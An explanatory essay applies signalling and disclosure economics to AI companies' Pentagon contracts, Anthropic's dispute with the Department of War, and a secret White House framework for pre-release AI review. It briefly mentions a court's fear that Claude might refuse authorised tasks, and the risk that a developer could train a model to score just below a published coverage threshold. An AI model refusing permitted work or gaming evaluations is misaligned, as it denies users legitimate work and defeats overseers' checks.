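Most speakers care at least somewhat about the truth, but they can still be biased. Suppose there are 100 companies whose contracts contain an effective ban and 100 whose contracts don't. All of the first group announce a ban. In the second group, ten are willing to lie and 90 say only what they believe. If nobody is biased, only the ten liars announce a ban, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 100 to 10, or 10. But if 30% of the honest companies have convinced themselves that a weak clause is effective, another 27 announce a ban, and the ratio falls to 100 to 37, or about 2.7. In this example, sincere bias weakens the evidence more than lying does, although the announcement still makes an effective ban somewhat more likely.

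The same reasoning applies to critics. A campaign group that would have condemned any military contract tells us almost nothing by condemning this one, but its condemnation isn't evidence that the contract is good.

A speaker's motive should count only for claims the hearer has to take on trust. Anyone can check Carson's argument about single searches against the published clause, so it makes no difference who funds his group. But outsiders can't read the provision on the NSA, so his connection to Anthropic is a reason to give less weight to his doubt that the contract really excludes the agency.

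## When words carry information and when actions do

A speaker with a motive to exaggerate can still give a hearer some information, and economists have worked out how much. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows the truth and a hearer who must act on what the speaker says. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it carries no penalty or reward in itself and the hearer can't check it. The two want somewhat different outcomes, and both know how much their preferences differ.

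### The cheap talk model

In the standard example, the truth is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Here 0 stands for a contract that restricts nothing, and 1 stands for a contract that strictly enforces every limit a company advertises. The public wants to estimate this number accurately. The company wants the public's estimate to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, b.

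A company won't keep reporting exact figures honestly. Suppose b is 1/20 and the public believes whatever figure it hears. A company whose contract rates 0.50 will report 0.55. If the public learns to subtract 0.05, the company will report 0.60, and the inflation will continue until the figures mean nothing.

Vague messages can survive, because a company that has only a few widely spaced words to choose from may find the next one up too much of an exaggeration. Suppose it can say "weak", "moderate" or "strong", and the public responds to each word by guessing the middle of the range of contracts that it describes. A company exactly on the border between two words must be equally happy with either, or it would not be on the border. The estimate it wants, which is the truth plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two guesses. If the range below the border has length L and the range above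 it has length M, the halfway point is (M − L)/4 above the border. This has to equal b, so:

M = L + 4b

With b = 1/20, each range is 0.2 longer than the one below it. Three ranges fill the scale if their lengths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. The public's guesses are 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A fourth word won't fit, because even if the shortest range had no length, the other three would add up to 1.2.

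| Bias (b) | Most messages | Cut-offs | Cut in the hearer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

The larger the conflict of interest, the vaguer an assurance must be to be credible. When b is 1/4 or more, every company would say "strong", so the word would convey no information. When b is 1/20, "weak" covers the bottom 13% of contracts and "strong" covers more than half, so a company that calls its limits weak is being much more precise than one that calls them strong.

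The table gives the best possible outcomes. The public may also ignore everything the company says, in which case the company has no reason to choose its words carefully. On the other hand, *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that several rounds of conversation can improve on a single message when b is between 1/8 and about 0.35, so 1/4 is not a strict limit.

The model assumes that the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. If a company wants the public to think its contract is as strict as possible, whatever the contract says, its cheap talk conveys no information. OpenAI is probably somewhere in between. It gains from looking strict, but its customer, the Pentagon, has objected loudly to suppliers' limits, and some OpenAI staff can compare the company's statements with the contract.

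People in experiments are more honest than the model predicts. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), the economists Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang had participants play this game with different biases. Less information got through as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but senders revealed more of the truth than predicted, and receivers relied on their messages more. One explanation is that people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Some senders just tell the truth and some receivers just believe them, while other senders exaggerate enough to exploit trusting receivers. A company whose lawyers and press officers review each sentence probably thinks further ahead than a volunteer in a laboratory, so outsiders should expect less of this extra honesty from it.

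### Reputation and opposed speakers

A speaker who will need to be believed again has a reason to tell the truth now. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes a hearer who doesn't know whether an informant is a friend or an enemy. Both give accurate information at first, but the enemy does so to build trust, then lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing it. Juan Pujol, a double agent working for Britain, sent Germany a good deal of true information during the Second World War. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, he reported that they were a diversion from a larger attack near Calais. His report helped persuade German commanders to keep forces there. A company's accurate statements about small matters are therefore weaker evidence that it is telling the truth about a large one, especially if it could expect to keep a lie secret for decades.

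Speakers with opposed interests can also reveal more together than either would alone. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that if speakers can hide facts but not forge them, even an unsophisticated listener can reach the right decision, because each side has reason to reveal what the other hides. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that when a listener can't check what two experts say, consulting both always helps if their biases run in opposite directions, but never if they run in the same direction.

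These models assume that both speakers know the truth, but critics of a secret contract often don't. The Information published what it said was a memo of 27 February in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater". Amodei had a motive to expose a weak contract and knew what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic, but there is no sign that he had read the contract OpenAI signed.

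Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon dealt more directly with the models. Both sides knew what they had said in the negotiations and how Anthropic supplied its model, Claude, and each wanted to prove the other wrong. The Pentagon had warned in a memo of "backdoors" through which Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California noted in a 27 August ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), that the government had since backed away from this claim. Neither side disputed that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

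The same evidence weakens Anthropic's position in a different argument. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see the military's prompts. The military version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the system couldn't block anything. OpenAI had written in February that other AI companies relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. That now looks largely right for Anthropic's earlier deployment, although Anthropic also trained its models to behave safely. Anthropic had little reason to advertise this lack of control until it needed to persuade a court that it couldn't sabotage anything.

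### Penalties and costly signals

Most theories assume either that speakers can lie without penalty, which economists call cheap talk, or that they can't lie at all. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, studies the case in between, where speakers can lie but face a penalty for it. Speakers still exaggerate in such models, but listeners can learn more than they would from cheap talk.

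The Pentagon's account of its negotiations with Anthropic became narrower when an official had to give it in a court declaration, where a knowing lie is a crime. In the memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a declaration three weeks later, he based this claim on a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of their red lines, which is a much smaller demand. But penalties deter less when lies are hard to detect. If a false statement about a classified contract has a 2% chance of being discovered, a $100 million penalty deters about as much as a certain loss of $2 million.

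Actions can be more informative than words. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence imagined employers who can't tell able workers, who are worth 2 to them, from less able ones, who are worth 1. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, an able worker spends 0.75 to earn 1 more, but a less able worker would have to spend 1.5. Only able workers get the education, so employers can identify them by it even if it teaches them nothing.

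A signal can also work when it costs every speaker the same, if some gain more from it than others. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) builds on earlier work showing that a speaker who visibly wastes money can convey more than words alone allow. In both cases, it helps to ask whether a speaker whose claim was false would still have found the act worth its cost. If an expensive act brings publicity worth as much as it cost, the hearer may learn very little from it.

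### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

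On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would cut it off from other agencies and military contractors and designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

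Amodei therefore knew about the threatened measures before he refused. Anthropic later told the court that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, many times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon contract. It made that estimate to win a lawsuit, so it may be high. In April an appeals court described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

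Google's experience makes the threatened penalty look unusual. After more than 3,000 employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, Google chose not to seek follow-on work. According to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Google won other contracts with defence and intelligence agencies over the next three years. The withdrawal turned out to have lost Google little, so it is weaker evidence of the company's priorities.

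Amodei may have thought Hegseth was bluffing, since the two threats were hard to reconcile. One treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. If he saw a 30% chance of losing $3 billion, the expected loss was $900 million, which is much less than the full amount but still a lot to risk for two clauses.

Anthropic also had something to gain. In his memo, Michael accused it of using the negotiations "for Anthropic's own public relations", and Hegseth called its stance "corporate virtue-signaling". Both men were Anthropic's opponents, but their objection is serious. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists supporters including employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and a group of "values-led investors", which gives some idea of the goodwill the company gained. The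 good opinion of researchers and investors is worth money to an AI company. But the dispute hurt Anthropic's standing elsewhere. The company says the designation damaged its reputation ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The less profitable the refusal looked on 26 February, the stronger the evidence it gives that Anthropic sincerely valued the two limits. Suppose 40% of companies that sincerely valued them would have refused under this threat, and 5% of companies that valued them only as publicity. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises a 50% belief in Anthropic's sincerity to 89%. If the publicity looked so valuable that 20% of the insincere companies would have refused, the ratio is 2 and the belief rises to 67%. The threat covered so much of Anthropic's business that 5%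 seems closer than 20%, but the size of the reputational gain is a guess.

The evidence concerns Anthropic's priorities on two uses of its models, not whether the models are safe. Anthropic admitted a weakness, since one of its reasons for refusing was that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, but nobody established that it was less risky. The refusal also doesn't show that the two limits had worked. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it could have defended the limits sincerely while someone was breaking them.

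### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have struck down only one designation. In August Lin ruled that the first was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court probably would, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

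The courts disagreed about what Anthropic was punished for, and this affects what its refusal signalled. The appeals court attributed the punishment to Anthropic's rejection of the contract terms, not its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). On that view, the company could not have kept its limits without being punished. Lin thought the government would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it publicly. If so, part of the punishment was for the publicity, and Anthropic might have kept its limits with a lighter punishment by staying quiet.

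The courts also tested different versions of the Pentagon's claim. Hegseth's determination used a label that most people would associate with sabotage, but the Pentagon's behaviour doesn't fit that reading well. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The time needed to replace a supplier may explain the six months, but it doesn't explain the email. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

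The appeals court didn't need to find that Anthropic was hostile. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, reports that the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a system without any bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that Congress had meant deliberate subversion. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The Pentagon has thus won, for now, on a broad legal meaning of "risk" that requires no ill intent. Most people would take the label to suggest sabotage, though, and the Pentagon's own actions count against that.

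### OpenAI's excerpts

The Pentagon, OpenAI's own staff or a FOIA release could have exposed an invented quotation, so OpenAI's decision to publish parts of its contract is one more reason to think the words are genuine. It is much weaker evidence that the rest of the contract is as protective, because a company with a weak contract can publish flattering passages at almost no risk. If 80% of companies with strong contracts would publish such excerpts, and 70% of companies with weak ones would, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a 50% belief that the contract is strong should rise only to 53%.

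OpenAI also said that it opposed Anthropic's designation and had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. These statements went slightly against its commercial interest, since the sanctions hurt a competitor. They may reflect real concern about how the government treats AI companies, but they aren't evidence of what OpenAI's contract says.

OpenAI's signing of the contract was also an action, and observers should judge it by the same figures as Anthropic's refusal. If 40% of sincere companies and 5% of publicity-minded ones would have refused, then 60% and 95% would have signed. Signing therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.63 (60/95), which lowers a 50% belief in OpenAI's sincerity to 39%. The drop is modest because a sincere company might sign if it trusted its technical safeguards more than contract clauses.

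OpenAI told The Intercept that it had rejected the request for "minimal refusal rates". If that is true, OpenAI made a smaller refusal of its own, but it seems to have lost little by doing so, since the Pentagon signed anyway.

The Pentagon's actions also bear on OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safety stack. The department told the courts that it couldn't trust a supplier that might build its own moral judgments into a model, yet OpenAI says the same department let it decide which safeguards to run. Either OpenAI's discretion is narrower than it sounds, or the Pentagon's real objection to Anthropic was something else. Lin's finding of retaliation supports the second explanation, while the appeals court's reasoning is more compatible with the first.

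## What silence and redaction tell you

OpenAI chose which parts of its Pentagon contract to quote and which to leave out. Readers may be right to treat an omission like this as an admission or to ignore it, depending mainly on whether the speaker was free to say more.

### Why silence can mean bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied speakers who can withhold the truth but can't lie about it. Suppose many companies have contracts that vary in strictness from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each company wants the public to think its contract is strict, and can prove how strict it is by publishing it.

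If all the companies stayed silent, the public would guess 0.5 for each. Companies above 0.5 would then publish, because the public is underrating them. The public would realise the remaining companies are below 0.5 and lower its guess to 0.25, so companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling, and it means the public should assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

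Something like this happened with salad dressing in the early 1990s, when nutrition labels were voluntary on many American foods. The economist Alan Mathios found that the low-fat dressings in a group of New York supermarkets all had labels, while most of the higher-fat ones didn't. But the fattiest dressings lost market share once labels became compulsory, so shoppers hadn't fully inferred from the missing labels how fatty those dressings were.

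### When the law may forbid an answer

Unravelling fails if the public can't tell whether someone who stays silent could have spoken. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers who may have no news to report, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the result in 1988. The same mathematics applies when secrecy law may prevent a company from publishing.

Let q be the probability that the law bars a company from publishing, whatever its contract contains. A company that is free to publish will do so only if its contract is stricter than the public would guess from silence. Call that guess t. Barred companies make up a share q of the total and have an average strictness of 1/2. Free companies that stay silent make up a share (1 − q)t and have an average of t/2. The public's guess has to equal the average of all the silent companies:

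t = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t]

The solution is:

t = √q ÷ (1 + √q)

For example, take 1,000 companies with q = 0.25. The law bars 250 of them from disclosing their contracts, which average 1/2. Of the 750 companies free to disclose, the 250 with contracts below 1/3 stay silent, and their contracts average 1/6. The contracts of all 500 silent companies therefore average 1/3, the same as the cut-off the free companies used.

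| Chance that the law bars disclosure (q) | Expected strictness after silence | Share of silent companies that were barred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.04 | 1/6 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 0.64 | 4/9 | 80% |
| 1 | 1/2 | All |

Silence is always somewhat bad news unless the law bars everyone from speaking, but at q = 0.64 it lowers the guess only from 1/2 to 4/9. So it helps to find out whether a particular speaker was free to speak. In the example with q = 0.25, an observer who learns that a silent company could have published should lower the guess from 1/3 to 1/6, while one who learns that the law barred it should raise the guess back to 1/2.

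When an organisation is banned from publishing anything, its silence about a single case is uninformative. In June 2026 a senator asked the White House about reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If this is true, the lack of a CAISI report on a new model tells us almost nothing about the model, because CAISI would have kept a good result secret too.

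The model also depends on the speaker not controlling the ban. A government can classify its own rules, but a company usually can't classify its own contract, so secrecy law is a weaker excuse for a government that doesn't publish than for a company.

### How people react to silence

Most people don't reason this way without practice. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had volunteers play a disclosure game. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or reveal nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

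The first players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones. Many of the second players were too trusting and guessed too high when the number was hidden, as the first players expected. The second players did better when they learned the true number after every round. People trying to judge secret agreements rarely get that kind of feedback.

The players in this experiment were always free to reveal the number. When the law may forbid disclosure, an observer can also make the opposite mistake and assume that every redaction hides something bad.

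### The secret review framework

The US government's rules for reviewing AI models before release are a current test of this reasoning. President Trump ordered them on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The NSA director would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

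In the same period, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Developers could use it to ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to others, and help select "trusted partners" who would get it early. Trump's order describes the measuring process as classified, but not the framework. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

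On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted the official as adding, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House didn't intend to publish the framework and that the order didn't require it to.

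Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, filed FOIA requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. The group would probably have objected to any secret rules from this administration, so the lawsuit alone is poor evidence that the framework hides something bad, and the government's responses to it are more informative.

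When Protect Democracy sued, the agencies had produced nothing in more than three weeks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had blamed limited resources. This delay is barely evidence of anything, because long delays are common. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even simple ones.

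The White House science office then released 132 pages in mid-September, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The page count doesn't show how much the government is hiding, because email records often repeat the same thread many times.

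On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The refusal doesn't show that the government broke the September agreement, though The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents it as coming despite that agreement. An agency that agrees to look for records can usually still claim that they are exempt.

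### How to read a Vaughn index

ONCD attached a Vaughn index to its letter. The index, named after the 1973 appeals court decision *Vaughn v. Rosen*, describes each withheld record and lists the legal exemption claimed for it. Without one, a requester would have to argue about documents they know nothing about. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries.

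| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires or allows agencies to withhold. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Exemption 5 protects legal advice, internal deliberations and some communications involving the president.

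The titles and dates support some earlier claims. A document with the right name existed by 31 July, one day before the deadline, so the official who called the framework complete was probably telling the truth. The dates show that the government was approving trusted partners at least five weeks before it had a finished framework. This agrees with Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which cites news reports from late June that OpenAI had limited its new models to partners the government had vetted.

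The framework's length is a rougher guide. In seven pages, it has to cover six subjects on which the order says the government must satisfy developers before it gets access to their models, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. It also has to explain how a developer finds out whether a model is covered and how the parties choose partners. That leaves less than a page on average for each of the eight subjects, which is too little for a detailed rulebook. The framework could still refer to longer documents, and the technical tests belong to the separate classified process.

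The reasons given for an exemption can reveal facts too. ONCD said it withheld the 28 messages because the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. Outsiders therefore know that developers propose their own customers and the government clears some or all of them, which the White House hadn't announced.

Records missing from the list can also be informative. Protect Democracy had asked for the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July. The index has no entry described that way. The terms may not exist in writing, the agencies may have searched too narrowly, or another agency may hold them. The only record the government offers on legal authority is a draft of the order, written nine days before Trump signed it. That suggests officials wrote no separate legal opinion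 on the finished framework, although they may have thought a voluntary scheme didn't need one.

### Unclassified in August, Exemption 1 in October

The White House official's remark on 3 August implied that the framework was unclassified. Twelve weeks later ONCD withheld it under Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information, and warned of "grave damage to national security". This discrepancy could have several innocent explanations.

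The official may have been speaking loosely. Read literally, the remark was about unclassified "things" in general and didn't mention the framework's status. But it would be an odd reply to a question about a classified document, and Protect Democracy understandably took it as an admission.

The government may have classified the document later. The 2009 executive order on classification lets an agency classify a document even after receiving a FOIA request for it, as long as the agency hasn't already released the information to the public and a senior official takes part in the decision. Later classification would make both statements true. It would also mean that the government had shown the document to companies before deciding that its release would gravely harm the country.

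Agencies also change or add exemptions for ordinary reasons. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the military's Special Operations Command first withheld two sentences of a report under Exemption 5 alone. It later clarified in its Vaughn index that Exemption 1 also applied.

Finally, an otherwise unclassified framework may contain a few classified details, such as the threshold at which a model counts as covered. This is the most plausible explanation, but it would justify withholding only part of the document. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado restated the rule that an agency must release the non-exempt parts of a document unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt ones. ONCD said it couldn't separate anything out. But its own index gives the framework's title and date, so at least those were safe to release, and some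 of the headings may be too.

Courts sometimes split even very short documents into parts to release and parts to withhold. The Justice Department's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026) describes a dispute over a two-page list of any security clearances that Elon Musk holds. The judge granted the government's request to redact more information from the second page.

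Exemption 3 may help the government withhold the whole framework. FOIA Advisor reports one court's view that an agency that has properly withheld a record under that exemption need not release any part of it. For these records, ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences. The law seems a poor fit for procedures that the government wrote itself.

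Exemption 5 also looks doubtful for a finished framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request and argued in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". The exemption's protection for internal deliberation mostly covers drafts and advice, and the government had already shown this text to outside companies. The protection for presidential communications is broader but has limits. In 2013 Judge Ellen Huvelle rejected the government's use of it to withhold a presidential directive on foreign aid and ordered the directive's release, partly because it was unclassified and officials had circulated it widely.

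Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November. Even a government victory wouldn't prove that release would be harmful, because judges usually defer to agencies on national security. *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026* (Mulvey, 2026) describes a February 2026 case against the CIA in which a judge accepted Exemption 1 because the agency had "plausibly" explained why the records were still sensitive, and declined to inspect the records. A government defeat would be stronger evidence because deference is less likely to explain it. Judges do sometimes reject an agency's explanations. In another CIA case, the court had ordered the agency to redo its release and update its Vaughn index, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*.

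### The government's reasons

The White House gave Semafor no reason for keeping the framework private. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest to defending the secrecy publicly when he told a security conference on 4 August that there were "specific security concerns" and that industry was sensitive to them too. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a flexible arrangement because formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. That would justify revising the framework often, but it doesn't justify hiding it, because the government could publish each new version.

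The security argument is strongest for the list of trusted partners. These organisations receive powerful models before anyone else, so publishing the list would show thieves where to look for the models. A customer list is also ordinary confidential business information, which Exemption 4 was written to protect. Publishing the exact threshold for coverage could let a developer train a model to score just below it.

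Some of the procedures may be sensitive too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which drew on people briefed at the 4 August meeting, reported that the framework limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. A general requirement to keep logs would hardly help an attacker, but a description of the storage system might.

None of this explains why the public can't know, in general terms, what counts as a covered model, which agencies take part, or what happens when officials find a danger. The secrecy also causes problems for companies. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that officials didn't let even the companies inside scan or photograph the final text, so those companies had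 to work partly from memory.

The critics include groups that seldom agree about regulation. Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more regulation, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, both signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Their agreement shows that people can object to the secrecy without wanting strict rules. The signatories hadn't seen the rules, so the letter doesn't show that the rules are bad.

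### How often officials classify too much

An Exemption 1 claim is more informative if officials usually classify only what they should. A 2006 audit by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, is better evidence of whether they do than the rough estimates quoted in Congress or the appeals panel's decisions, because the auditors read a sample of records.

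Agencies had removed at least 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives, mostly because they believed the records were still classified. Some had been available to researchers for years. Auditors checked 1,353 of the removed records and judged that 64% met the standard for classification, 24% clearly didn't, and 12% were questionable.

These were mostly old records, so the percentages may not carry over to a new AI policy. The auditors also worked for the government and may have been lenient. Still, officials were right about most of the records, so a classification label is some evidence that disclosure would do harm. They were also wrong often enough that the label isn't proof.

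Suppose officials would claim Exemption 1 for 90% of the documents that contain something dangerous to release, and for 40% of those that don't. The claim is then 2.25 times as likely if a document contains something dangerous, which raises a 50% belief that the framework does to 69%. The claim gives much less support to the idea that all seven pages are dangerous. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to describe how much of each partly exempt document was exempt and how that material was spread through it. A direct answer would help settle whether all seven pages are dangerous without revealing any of the text.

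ONCD's proposed rules, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), commit the office to "the fullest possible disclosure". Its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) confirms that its response letters tell requesters it has considered whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. Withholding all 60 pages could meet the commitment to fullest disclosure only if every page is sensitive, which seems unlikely for the framework and more plausible for the messages naming partners.

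### What the secrecy suggests about the framework

The White House's silence is poor evidence of whether its framework is strict or lenient. The unravelling argument would suggest that the framework is weak, and the official's August remark supports this, since it described the secrecy as a choice. But the argument also requires a speaker who knows what the audience would count as good news, and the White House has two audiences that disagree. Safety advocates would welcome strict rules, while many AI companies would not, and Cairncross had told the August conference that a regulatory regime would "strangle" innovation. The administration might therefore hide a strict framework from the companies or a lenient one from the safety advocates.

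The silence is better evidence that the framework is vague. Both audiences would prefer clear definitions, so an administration that had them would have had a reason to make them public. A Semafor column suggested in August that the government was hiding little because it hadn't yet worked out much. The text reportedly doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one source told Axios that the definition amounted to "you know what I mean". The framework's seven-page length also fits this explanation.

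When a company says its model "passed" government review, it may mean that officials tested the model and found nothing alarming, that they asked for changes and got them, or only that 30 days went by without an objection. The order provides for early access, a test of cyber capabilities and a choice of partners, but not for a pass or a fail, so a model released after a voluntary review hasn't necessarily met any standard. The government can still stop a release by other means. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide at 90 minutes' notice.

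## Weighing leaks, forced releases and insiders

The contents of a secret document sometimes become public against the wishes of those who kept it secret. An employee may leak it, a lawsuit may force an agency to release it, or someone who has read it may resign and describe it. A press office can't shape such evidence as easily as it shapes a statement. But a document may be forged, out of date or incomplete, and an insider may know less than their job title suggests.

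### Questions to ask of a document

An observer first needs to know whether a document is authentic. In September 2004 CBS News broadcast memos that cast doubt on George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. Critics pointed out that the type looked like it came from a modern word processor, and within two weeks CBS said it couldn't vouch for the memos. The man who supplied them admitted misleading the network about where he got them. How a document reached its publisher is usually better evidence of authenticity than how it looks, especially now that AI tools can easily imitate official papers.

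Forgers may also alter one page of a genuine set. In 2016 hackers stole emails from David Satter, an American journalist who writes about Russia. A pro-Russian group then posted them with one attachment changed, so that Satter seemed to be paying for articles critical of the Russian government. Anyone who checked a few of the other pages would have found them genuine and might have trusted the whole set.

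An authentic document may not be the final version. OpenAI announced its new surveillance wording on 2 March 2026, but Axios reported, citing people familiar with the deal, that the two sides had not yet formally signed it. A copy leaked that day could have matched OpenAI's announcement word for word without being in force.

An incomplete document can also make its terms look worse or better than they are. A page that permits "all lawful purposes" may be followed by exceptions, and a clause elsewhere may override a ban.

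It also helps to ask what the other side could say or release in reply. On 1 March 1917 American newspapers published a telegram in which Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. Many Americans suspected a British forgery until Zimmermann admitted two days later that the telegram was real. The other side can also release text, as OpenAI did when it published excerpts of its Pentagon contract the day after signing it. Since OpenAI can release contract language quickly when that helps its case, a denial from the company that quotes none is a little less reassuring than one that quotes some.

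### Leaks and plants

Observers should also ask who released a document and why. Anonymous disclosures look alike in a news story, but some come from officials defying their superiors and others from officials obeying them. The law professor David Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, distinguished unauthorised leaks from "plants", which the president or close advisers make or direct. He argued that much of what people call leaking consists of "pleaks", which fall between the two because the official has partial or implied permission.

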